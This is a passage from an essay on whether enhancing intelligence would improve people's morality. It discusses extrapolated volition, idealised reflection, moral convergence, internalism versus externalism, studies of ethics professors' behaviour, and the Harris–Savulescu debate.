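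Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can fail. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. If the distance is short, he would readily agree. If it is medium, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and if it is long, he would find the answer incomprehensible.

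Enhancement might make people's values less muddled, but it would probably also make them harder to explain to others. A woman who gained 30 IQ points might reach moral conclusions that she couldn't explain to her old friends, who would struggle to tell whether she had become wise or strange. When future values are this hard to explain, Yudkowsky advises trusting warnings more than instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-off future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp. He would not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The same rule seems sensible for enhanced people. If they object to a plan for reasons others can't follow, it may be worth waiting, but their unexplained enthusiasm for a plan is a poor reason to carry it out.

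He did not assume convergence. He also did not want a simple majority vote, since a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that learning changes what people want instead of revealing it. A hunter-gatherer wants to kill animals and become chief. With a different upbringing, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician. The post concludes that neither set of values is what he "really" wants. One commenter replied that we should ask the better-informed self what the hunter should want, not what that better-informed self would want for himself, just as people recommend films they don't want to see again. Railton's account of Lonnie works the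 same way. This approach explains why the hunter needn't take up mathematics, but it helps less if the mathematician now thinks hunting is wrong and advises the hunter to stop.

### Which reflection counts

Carlsmith used to regard idealised reflection as his best guess about the nature of value, but now doubts that it can provide a single standard. Brainwashing or a blow to the head can change someone's values, but nobody wants to count either as reflection, and it is hard to say what does count. The ideal judge of what time it is is whoever gets the time right, but an anti-realist can't pick the ideal moral judge this way because, on their view, there is no independent answer to get right.

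Requiring full information is not neutral, because a being that knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The giant can't explain why, except to say that the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but the giant says this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether the giant has seen something precious or gone wrong. Someone with 30 more IQ points would be much easier to talk to than the giant, but a parent could still face a milder version of this problem if her enhanced child's values seemed cold to her.

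People also can't learn from information alone how to settle a conflict between two things they care about. A minister could know every consequence of a tax and still be torn between fairness and growth.

The order in which people meet arguments may also matter. A student who meets Stoics at twenty might end up with different values from one who meets them at fifty, even if both eventually read the same books. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that turns its readers into egoists without any falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether to read it. She sees it as brainwashing now, but would call it an insight after reading it. One possible test is to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speech by an orator who could talk people into anything. But this test would also cast doubt on people's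 love for their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there, and few of them think they were tricked. The novel might also pass the test, if only its particular message has this effect.

People could choose the procedure for themselves, using the values they have now. Some would be torn about that choice as well, and others would choose badly, for instance by fixing their beliefs early and avoiding all evidence against them. Letting a person's idealised self choose is circular. It also rules out too little, since someone talked into a cult's values would probably approve of how the cult did it.

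There are several replies to these problems, some of which Carlsmith considers. Different procedures might produce similar results. If they don't, the disagreement may be tolerable because some cases can still be clear, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. If hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, she can treat torturing cats as a mistake, even though those selves disagree about other things. Another reply is to proceed in small steps, approving each one before taking it. A tired person can sleep before deciding, then gather more facts, then talk to people who disagree. Modest enhancement would be more like this than like a leap to a brain the size of a galaxy. Over many steps, though, the approved changes could add up to one that the original person would have refused.

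Carlsmith ends by treating hypothetical selves as advisers whom a person can ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend could reject that self. If this is right, an enhanced woman's values have no special authority over other people just because she has thought for longer. She would also still have to decide what kind of person to be, however much she knew.

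### Coherent people with repugnant aims

Street's evolutionary argument is against realism, and she thinks value depends on people's attitudes. Philosophers often object to such views with a thought experiment that Allan Gibbard based on the Roman emperor Caligula. This "ideally coherent" Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He is well informed, reasons without error and has no conflicting desires, so he would find nothing to correct on idealised reflection, and greater intelligence would only make him better at causing suffering.

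Street accepts that this Caligula makes no mistake by his own standards, but everyone else still has good reason, by their standards, to stop him. She also argues that someone so perfectly consistent in his cruelty would be more like an alien than a human, so people's intuitions about him may be unreliable. That seems fair, since actual cruel people usually want affection or respect as well, and resent cruelty when they are its victims. Reflection could therefore show them that their attitudes conflict.

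Parfit used a stranger example, a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog, discusses Street's answer. On one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict. An anti-realist can therefore criticise him because his preferences at different times conflict. A man who felt no such conflict would be harder to fault, though a realist will insist that he is still making a mistake.

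If Street is right, reflection might help Harriet, who dislikes her own spite, but it would not change Caligula. The moral benefit of enhancement would then depend on how many people are like Harriet.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people probably wouldn't come to agree after more thought, even though most seem to share many values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which people have enormous wealth and AI advisers far cleverer than any human. They ask whether most people with power would then converge on the correct view of what makes the future good, and want to act on it. By this they mean wanting to do whatever turns out to be best, so someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else mattered more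 wouldn't qualify.

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying people's preferences matters will both vote for a new hospital. With much better technology, they would want different things. The first might aim for uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second could regard that as a disaster.

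People also have reasons to conform, because unusual moral views invite disapproval and make it harder to trade and cooperate. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until 1890, when the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against it. The Church was under intense pressure from the US government at the time. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence of what people would conclude if they thought freely.

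Moorhouse and MacAskill add that nobody has reflected very much yet, so people whose moral views are close now could still end up far apart. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that past moral progress shows people's views converging, since the trends behind it may not last.

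### Two people on a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Suppose two people start with the same moral view, and each argument a person thinks through moves that person's view one step in a random direction. If the steps are independent and have an average squared length of 1, the squared distance between the two views grows by 2, on average, each time both people take a step. After n steps each, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between their views is √(2n), which is about 14 after 100 steps and ten times that, about 141, after 10,000.

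Now suppose each step also moves both people a tenth of the way toward the same fixed point. Let V be a person's average squared distance from that point. Closing a tenth of the gap multiplies V by 0.9², or 0.81, and the random step adds 1. V stops changing when V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 5.26. The average squared distance between the two people is twice that, or 10.5, so their typical distance apart levels off at about 3.2, however long they go on thinking.

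Other assumptions give other results:

| | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | 14 | 141 |
| Random steps half as long | 7 | 71 |
| Half the variance of each step is common to both | 10 | 100 |
| Pull towards one common point | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Pull towards two points 20 apart | 20 | 20 |

Greater intelligence might shorten the random steps, because intelligent people make fewer errors. If two people read the same books and talked to each other, they would also take some of the same steps, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped would happen if people grew up further together. Either change would slow their drift apart but not stop it. More reflection brings lasting agreement only if something pulls everyone towards the same point. If temperament pulls each person towards a different point, they will stay apart however intelligent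 they are.

The model is crude, since there may be limits to how far real moral views can drift. It also doesn't show whether the common point is a good one.

### The dilemma

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest two reasons why everyone might come to agree about morality. The arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or good experiences might, by their nature, lead anyone who has them to believe they are good. Both suggestions fit more naturally with realism than with anti-realism. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that neither position gives much reason to expect people to agree on the right moral view and act on it.

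If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But the correct view need not suit human wishes, and it might strike most people as weird or even alien. If internalism is also true, believing the correct view would give people some motivation to follow it, so they might prefer not to find out what it is, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true instead, they could accept the view and not care. Either way, a society that could discover the moral truth might not act on it.

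If anti-realism is true, morality is less likely to demand things that people don't want, but different people are less likely to agree. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if the speaker prefers it. For everybody else to agree with her, they would have to come to share her present preferences, which won't happen. A more sophisticated version uses her idealised preferences instead. If there were one correct way to idealise them, the anti-realist would be accepting objective standards after all. If people choose their own ways, the result depends on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters", meaning choices that neither facts nor logic settle.

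Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still face many such choices. They would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain could produce it most efficiently. Future technology might create experiences no human has ever had, and the two could rank them quite differently. People who are not utilitarians would face further choices, such as how to weigh pleasure against knowledge or whether wild nature matters in itself. Even the method of reflection involves choices, such as how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

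Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill they expect that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will have changed too much by then for anyone to count on this. They compare the expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

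They do not think better advice would remove the problem. Politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and other people might choose artificial advisers the same way. A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that endless reflection would leave him with no reason to put her interests above a stranger's, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

Greater wealth could make people more generous, since most selfish wants are easier to satisfy than the wish to do good. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If enhancement makes people richer, these figures are a reason to doubt that the money alone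 would make them much more generous.

### Trade without agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial convergence. Even if only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, reached the correct view and cared enough to act on it, they could bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

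Bargains like this work best between groups that want different things. Two groups that both care about worship but follow different gods have little to offer each other, and each might do better trading with environmentalists. Trade also requires power to be spread widely enough that people with the correct view have some, since a majority could ban what a minority values most. Threats may be the worst danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort money from someone who does. If he carries out the threat, the world is worse, and if the victim pays, the victim has less money for the things he thinks matter. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5 to 10%, partly because of the case for trade.

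Enhanced people might be good at finding such bargains, so a smarter society could run better without anyone in it becoming more moral. They would probably also be better at making threats. The terms of a bargain depend on what each side could do without it, so unenhanced people would get worse terms if the enhanced held most of the wealth.

### Whether the target is too narrow

*Convergence and Compromise* compares the best possible future to a small, distant island and concludes that people will probably miss it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse took questions, one reader therefore suggested that society work on improving the ship instead of aiming for the island. By this he meant looking for institutions that reliably make society better, and he listed bioenhancement among the means.

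Another reader argued that if future people will be very different from us, we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on balance. Moorhouse answered that several coherent views make such change less worrying. Someone might trust future people to converge on whatever is really valuable, or to reflect in a way that is close enough to her own idealised reflection. Or she might only want her own part of the world to go as she likes and the rest to avoid anything repugnant. He thought the essay weakened these views, but called them "not totally doomed". He also warned against dismissing a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible, since it could still be vastly better than the present.

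This last point limits how far the essay counts against the prediction about enhanced people. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a standard so strict that two utilitarians can fail it by disagreeing about which pleasures are best. Better behaviour doesn't require that much agreement. Enhanced people could disagree for ever about what to do with distant galaxies and still all think cruelty and fraud are wrong. But most people already think so, so this is no reason to expect enhanced people to be better. Any improvement in their moral judgement would have to be on questions that divide people now, such as how much they owe to strangers or whether they may eat animals. Some of that disagreement comes from factual errors and inconsistencies, which greater intelligence could help correct. The rest may come from what people care about most, and an anti-realist has no reason to expect greater intelligence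 to change that in the same direction for everyone.

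## Whether knowing what is right leads people to do it

Even if enhancement improved people's moral judgement, they would still have to act on it. The most optimistic view, and one of the oldest, is that nobody does wrong knowingly, so all wrongdoing comes from ignorance. Socrates argues for this in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*. If he is right, anything that makes people better judges of what to do will also make them behave better.

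### Socrates, Aristotle and Hume

Socrates disagrees with most people, who think a man can know what is best and do something else because pleasure overcomes him. He replies by supposing that the best course for the man is whatever gives him the most pleasure and the least pain over his whole life. The popular explanation then sounds absurd, since it means that the man chose less pleasure because pleasure overcame him. Socrates thinks the man misjudged the amounts. The pleasure of a drink tonight seems greater than the pain of a headache tomorrow because it is nearer, just as a nearby hut looks bigger than a distant tower. Socrates's remedy is skill at measuring pleasures and pains, and greater intelligence might well help with that.

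The argument works only if people want a single thing, such as their own lifetime pleasure. The fund manager who cheats his investors might measure everything correctly and find that fraud gives him a very pleasant life, because the pain falls on other people. In other dialogues Socrates argues that injustice damages the wrongdoer's own soul, which would mean the fund manager has miscalculated, but this is an additional claim that many clever people don't believe.

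Aristotle objects in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates's view plainly conflicts with what people observe. He thinks people often show weakness of will, which means acting against their own judgement of what is best. He compares the weak-willed person to a drunk who recites the verses of the philosopher Empedocles correctly but isn't influenced by them. Aristotle admits that Socrates is partly right, since a person who gives in doesn't have knowledge in the full sense at that moment. But more information wouldn't help that person, who can already say what is best.

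Aristotle also distinguishes cleverness, the ability to find the means to a goal, from practical wisdom, which requires good aims as well. He considers cleverness admirable when the goal is good but mere villainy when it is bad. He thinks people get good aims mainly from upbringing and habit. If enhancement raises only cleverness, its moral effect will depend on what each person already wanted.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume went further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can use reason to learn what exists and what causes what, but only a desire can make them care. Reason can still change what people do by correcting a false belief behind a desire, as when someone stops wanting a fruit on learning that it tastes foul, or by finding a better way to get what they want. Better reasoning would therefore help a woman do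 more good if she wants to help the poor but gives to a useless charity, though it wouldn't have that effect on a man who doesn't care about the poor.

Hume also argued that people think reason can overcome desire because some desires, such as a general goodwill towards others, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. On his view, someone who calmly decides to keep a promise instead of going to the beach is acting on the stronger of two desires. The moral effect of enhancement would then depend on how much calm goodwill people already have.

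### What internalism and externalism predict

Suppose Nadia thinks that giving to charity is optional. After gaining 30 IQ points, she works through the arguments and concludes that she ought to give $4,000 a year to poor strangers.

If Nadia becomes convinced that she ought to give money to charity, an internalist expects this judgement to bring some new motivation. In Michael Smith's version, from *The Moral Problem*, someone who judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational, for instance because she is depressed or exhausted. An externalist says that Nadia's motivation depends on what else she wants. If she already wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, her new belief will lead her to want to give. If she has no such desire, she will keep the money despite her new belief.

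Smith thinks externalists misdescribe good people. When good people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too, and externalists have to explain this by a general desire to do right. But a good father helps his daughter because he loves her, not because helping her is right. Externalists can reply that people may have both motives. This reply seems especially strong in Nadia's case, because she doesn't know or love the strangers and an argument has just persuaded her to help them, so one would expect her to need a general desire to do right. Many of the judgements that enhancement might improve are like hers.

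If Nadia is an ordinary conscientious person, internalists and externalists both expect her to feel some motivation to give, but neither theory lets us predict how strong it will be. She might be moved enough to give $300 but not $4,000. That would satisfy the internalist's requirement but do little for the poor. Both sides also accept that weakness of will happens, although internalists find it harder to explain.

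Nadia could also stop reading when she sees where the argument is going. Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry that people might avoid an unwelcome moral truth has some experimental support. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had students choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About 74% chose the equal split. Other students knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's, which they could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% didn't click, and selfish choices were much more common than in the first group. The students who didn't click apparently cared enough about fairness to avoid learning what it required. A more intelligent person might be better at recognizing what information to avoid.

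### Psychopathy as a test case

Internalists and externalists disagree most clearly about people who don't care about morality at all. The usual real-life example is psychopaths, whom psychologists identify by traits such as callousness, shallow emotions, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. Many psychopaths readily say that assault is wrong, and some of them commit it without apparent reluctance or remorse. An externalist can take them at their word and say that they know assault is wrong but don't care.

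Internalists usually reply that psychopaths don't really judge anything to be wrong, and only use the word to report what other people condemn, as an atheist might list the seven deadly sins. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported some evidence for this. He asked men in high-security British hospitals about moral violations, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think that if a teacher allowed both, hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. The psychopathic men didn't make this distinction, and treated both as wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suspected they were trying to look reformed.

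In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive for prisoners to look good by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to say which. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. But someone could sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people think, so an internalist can still deny that the prisoners were making sincere moral judgements.

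The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some patients with brain damage provide a better test, because they once had ordinary moral motives. One such patient, known as EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. His IQ remained well above average and he still reasoned well about moral dilemmas, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, couldn't keep a job and went through two divorces. But his failings look more like imprudence than wickedness, and the dilemmas he discussed were hypothetical. Internalists can say he lost the ability to judge what he himself should do in the moment.

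Whichever theory is right, we should expect greater intelligence to do little to improve how psychopaths behave. If they know right from wrong and don't care, better reasoning will give them more knowledge that they don't care about. If they can't make sincere moral judgements, the cause isn't a lack of puzzle-solving ability, because many of them already have normal or high IQs. For everyone else, the important question is how much a change in moral judgement changes behaviour, which researchers can measure.

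### How ethics professors behave

Professional ethicists spend their careers practising moral reasoning. If better reasoning leads to better conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports 18 comparisons between American ethicists and other academics, mostly philosophers who specialise in other subjects. The researchers looked for behaviour they could count, including some that people did not know was being observed. They sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, checked public voting records, and counted the cups that audiences left behind at philosophy conferences. They also surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments.

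| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes cast per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Paid the conference fee | 74% | 76% | – |
| Left a cup behind | 17% | 18% | – |
| Gave blood recently* | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Registered as an organ donor* | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| No contact with their mother for over 30 days* | 10% | 11% | 8% |
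| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal* | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Gave at least 3% of income to charity* | 66% | 42% | 63% |

*Professors' own reports*

The worst result for ethicists came from libraries. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf in leading American and British libraries, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. Schwitzgebel and Rust chose obscure books that mostly specialists would read, but they couldn't tell who had taken them. One of the better results came from sessions on environmental ethics, where 3% of the audience left rubbish behind, compared with 12% at other sessions. The 3% figure is based on only 67 people. Ethicists also compared well with other philosophers on charitable giving, but not with professors in other departments.

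Combining 17 of the measures, Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them. This method gives a vote, a coffee cup and a phone call equal weight, although they differ in importance. Still, the result makes a large average difference on everyday matters of this kind unlikely. When other philosophers were asked at a conference, only 35% said that ethicists behave better than non-ethicists, while 46% said about the same and 19% said worse.

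Ethicists do hold stricter views. Sixty percent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. They were also less likely to say that a typical professor needn't give anything to charity. Ethicists were 41 points more likely than professors in other departments to condemn eating meat, but only 8 points less likely to have eaten it the previous evening. If the extra 41% had otherwise eaten like those professors and had all given up such meat, the gap in behaviour would have been about 18 points (0.41 × 45), not 41, because only 45% of those professors had eaten it that evening.

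Ethicists were no more likely than the others to live by their own standards. The average correlation between the professors' moral views and their behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. Ethicists' views about voting correlated more strongly with whether they voted than other professors' views did (0.36 against 0.01), but their views about charity correlated less strongly with their giving (0.33 against 0.62).

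Some of these figures are self-reported, and self-reports can be badly wrong. Most of the surveyed professors claimed to answer at least 95% of student emails, but only about 60% of the fake student emails sent to test them got a reply. Professors who said it was wrong to ignore student emails were not significantly more likely to answer the fake ones.

Researchers elsewhere have found similar results. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again reported behaving no better on most issues, and on some they held more lenient views than their colleagues. The main exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported eating less meat. Hou, Ding and Yu (2024) ran a Chinese version, also called *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, and found few differences,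 except that ethicists expressed stricter views on eating meat and paying academic membership fees and reported behaving accordingly. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors they approached replied, about 8%, so the respondents may not be typical.

### What the professors can and cannot tell us

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents its findings as an initial challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has a lot of power over moral behaviour. The studies are useful for thinking about enhancement because ethicists have spent more time on moral questions than the comparison groups but probably differ little from them in intelligence. The studies therefore test whether practice at moral reasoning improves conduct, but provide little evidence about what a higher IQ would do.

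If people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to take up ethics, studying it could improve them and still leave them no better than anyone else. A professor who specializes in the foundations of moral language also may not have spent much time thinking about everyday moral questions, such as whether to call her mother.

Schwitzgebel later suggested another explanation in his essay *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*. He thinks most people try to be about as good as the people around them, not good by some absolute standard. An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is worse than she had thought will also think worse of her colleagues who eat it, so she can go on eating it and still be about average. If enhanced people compare themselves with each other in this way, the whole group's moral judgement could improve without much change in behaviour.

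### A class that changed what students bought

The best evidence on the other side also comes from Schwitzgebel, who published *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer in 2020. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups, one studying the ethics of eating meat and the other the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes.

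The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

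Here the change in behaviour was about as large as the change in opinion could explain. If the class persuaded an extra 14% of students, and all of them stopped buying meat, purchases would fall by about 7 points (0.14 × 52). Many students probably just cut down a little, including some who weren't convinced, since it is unlikely that everyone who was persuaded became a vegetarian.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer later studied about 700 more students and again found that they bought less meat after a class on the subject. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante ran a related experiment in which students at another American college heard a 50-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and health. Those students' meat purchases fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to a control group, and the effect lasted three years. This suggests that a single session can have lasting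 effects, but it is weaker evidence about moral reasoning because the talk also gave students selfish reasons to change.

The students' behaviour may have changed for reasons other than the arguments. The 2020 study couldn't separate the effect of the article from that of the video or the discussion. A student might have stopped eating chicken because the video disgusted her, or because she heard half her classmates criticise factory farms and wanted to fit in.

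The results for students and professors conflict less than they seem to. Meat is the topic on which ethicists differ most from other people. In the American survey, 27% of ethicists said they ate no meat from mammals in a typical week, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors. The survey was also too small to rule out an effect of the size found in students. The confidence interval for the difference between ethicists and professors in other departments ran from 18.5 points less meat-eating to 2.2 points more. The other philosophers are also a poor control group on this issue, because many of them have probably come across Singer's arguments.

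Eating meat may be an unusually easy habit to change. A student who decides against it can buy the bean burrito next to the beef one for about the same price. Vegetarianism also has a name and a community, and many people already feel uneasy about how farms treat animals. Giving away a tenth of one's income is harder. The class on charity might have been a good test of whether argument can change harder behavior, but it served only as the comparison for the class on meat. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of step 2, in which moral argument can change what people do when the change is easy and they already half want to make it.

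### Harris against Persson and Savulescu

Philosophers who write about enhancement disagree over whether better reasoning is enough to make people behave better. *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015) is the transcript of a debate in Belgrade between Harris and Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher then at Oxford. They agree about a great deal, including that it might be right to make a safe and effective moral enhancement compulsory. But Harris expects better thinking to lead to better conduct, and he thinks the most reliable way to improve people morally, now and for the foreseeable future, is to improve their intellectual powers.

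Harris's main reason for relying on thought is that the alternatives, drugs that act on emotions, are crude. A drug that increased sympathy might make someone rush to help a man who has fallen over in front of them and forget people out of sight who need help more. A drug that reduced aggression might leave a mother unable to defend her child. Harris thinks that people in a connected world need to extend their concern to distant strangers, which takes imagination and thought. This is a reasonable objection to drugs that act on a single emotion, but it doesn't show that thinking will lead people to do what is right.

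In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu argue that knowing what is right is not enough to make people do it. They think people behave badly mainly because their altruism and sense of justice are too weak, or extend only to their own group. Altruism here means wanting other people's lives to go well for their own sake. A sense of justice involves responding to others as they deserve, for example with gratitude for a favour or anger in proportion to an offence. To be good, people need these motives to be strong enough to overcome selfishness, nepotism and hostility to outsiders. Persson and Savulescu say that knowing racism rests on false beliefs is useful but doesn't remove every xenophobic reaction. They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade, and mention the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They want research into biological ways of strengthening moral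 motives, and consider it urgent because technology has made it so easy to do enormous harm.

Persson and Savulescu don't take sides between internalism and externalism. Their argument requires only that weakness of will exists, which both sides accept. Harris admits it too when he says that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. He thinks human freedom lies in the gap between knowing the good and doing it, and fears that moral enhancement would close that gap. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who would never dream of torturing anyone is no less free than someone who is tempted to.

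The evidence about ethicists and psychopaths supports Persson and Savulescu's claim that knowledge isn't enough, but it doesn't show that weak altruism and a weak sense of justice are to blame. A professor who ignores an email may be disorganised, and one who leaves a cup behind may have forgotten it. Harris can cite the students who gave up some meat after a class. He claims that reasoning is the most reliable method available, and there are few alternatives so far, since Persson and Savulescu concede that the biological techniques they want are not imminent. Harris could therefore be right even if reasoning is not very reliable.

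Each side could be right about different people. Suppose a man thinks he owes $1,000 a year to charity but is willing to give only half of that, so he gives $500. Doubling either his estimate of what he owes or the share he is willing to give would raise his giving to $1,000. If he were willing to give only 5%, he would give $50. Convincing him that he owes $2,000 would then add another $50, while raising the share to 50% would add $450. This optimistically assumes that the share wouldn't fall as the amount he thought he owed rose. But the example shows why better judgement would most improve the behaviour of people who are already conscientious, and least improve that of the people who cause the most trouble.

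### Whether judgement and motive can be separated

Self-control is hard to place on either side of this dispute. When asked how to close the gap between belief and action, Savulescu gives the example of Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, which he says helps children control their impulses and do what they know is right. Harris agrees that Ritalin is useful but counts it as a cognitive enhancer, because it helps children concentrate and do better at school.

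Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that cognitive and moral enhancement unavoidably overlap. They accept that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it, but they argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which requires wisdom as well as knowledge. They describe a man, Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he has neglected his friends and can't make ordinary decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but few would say his mind is flourishing. If wisdom includes knowing how to live well, and if no wise person can be wicked, as most writers on wisdom assume, then making people wiser also makes them morally better.

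They also argue that improving people's moral emotions would mean improving some of their judgements, which would blur the line between moral and cognitive enhancement. Moral people feel compassion, gratitude and anger at the right times, and many philosophers think these emotions consist at least partly of judgements. Martha Nussbaum holds that to be angry with someone is to judge that they have wronged you. A man who is furious with his neighbour for ignoring him may calm down when he learns that she is deaf.

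Persson and Savulescu could accept the example of the neighbour, since they never denied that some bad behaviour comes from mistakes. They are concerned about someone who has the facts right and still doesn't care, and calling care a kind of judgement doesn't make it easier to produce. The argument from wisdom has the same limitation as Pearce's broad definition of intelligence, because raising someone's IQ may not count as cognitive enhancement in this broad sense. It might only give someone like Derek a better memory. Experiments on professors and students can't settle a question about definitions. Carter and Gordon make a practical suggestion that avoids this question. Instead of asking whether an enhancement is cognitive or moral, they would ask which traits it changes and whether people would treat each other better as a result.

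### When the gap protects people

The Serbian philosopher Vojin Rakić thinks Harris dismisses the gap between belief and action too easily. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) restate his objection that cognitive enhancement might lead people to understand that racial prejudice is wrong without motivating them to act on that understanding. The studies of ethicists make this possibility easy to believe. It is a reason to doubt that better reasoning is enough, but not to doubt that it would help on average. Unlike Persson and Savulescu in their early work, Rakić wants moral enhancement to be voluntary, because he thinks compulsion would damage people's freedom.

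Rakić and Ćirković regard the gap between knowing what is right and doing it as perhaps the greatest predicament of human moral life, and suggest that a being who always did what it believed to be right would have a higher moral status than humans do. That would be an improvement only if its beliefs were good. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point in 1974 with an example from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, because Jim is another person's property. When the chance comes, he can't bring himself to do it, and he despises himself for being weak. With a stronger will and the same moral beliefs, Huck would have sent his friend back into slavery.

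## What intelligence predicts about conduct today

To find out whether more intelligent people behave better, researchers have to record what people with different intelligence test scores do and compare them, so studies of ethics professors can't show this. In most of the results, people with higher scores behaved better, though some of the differences are tiny.

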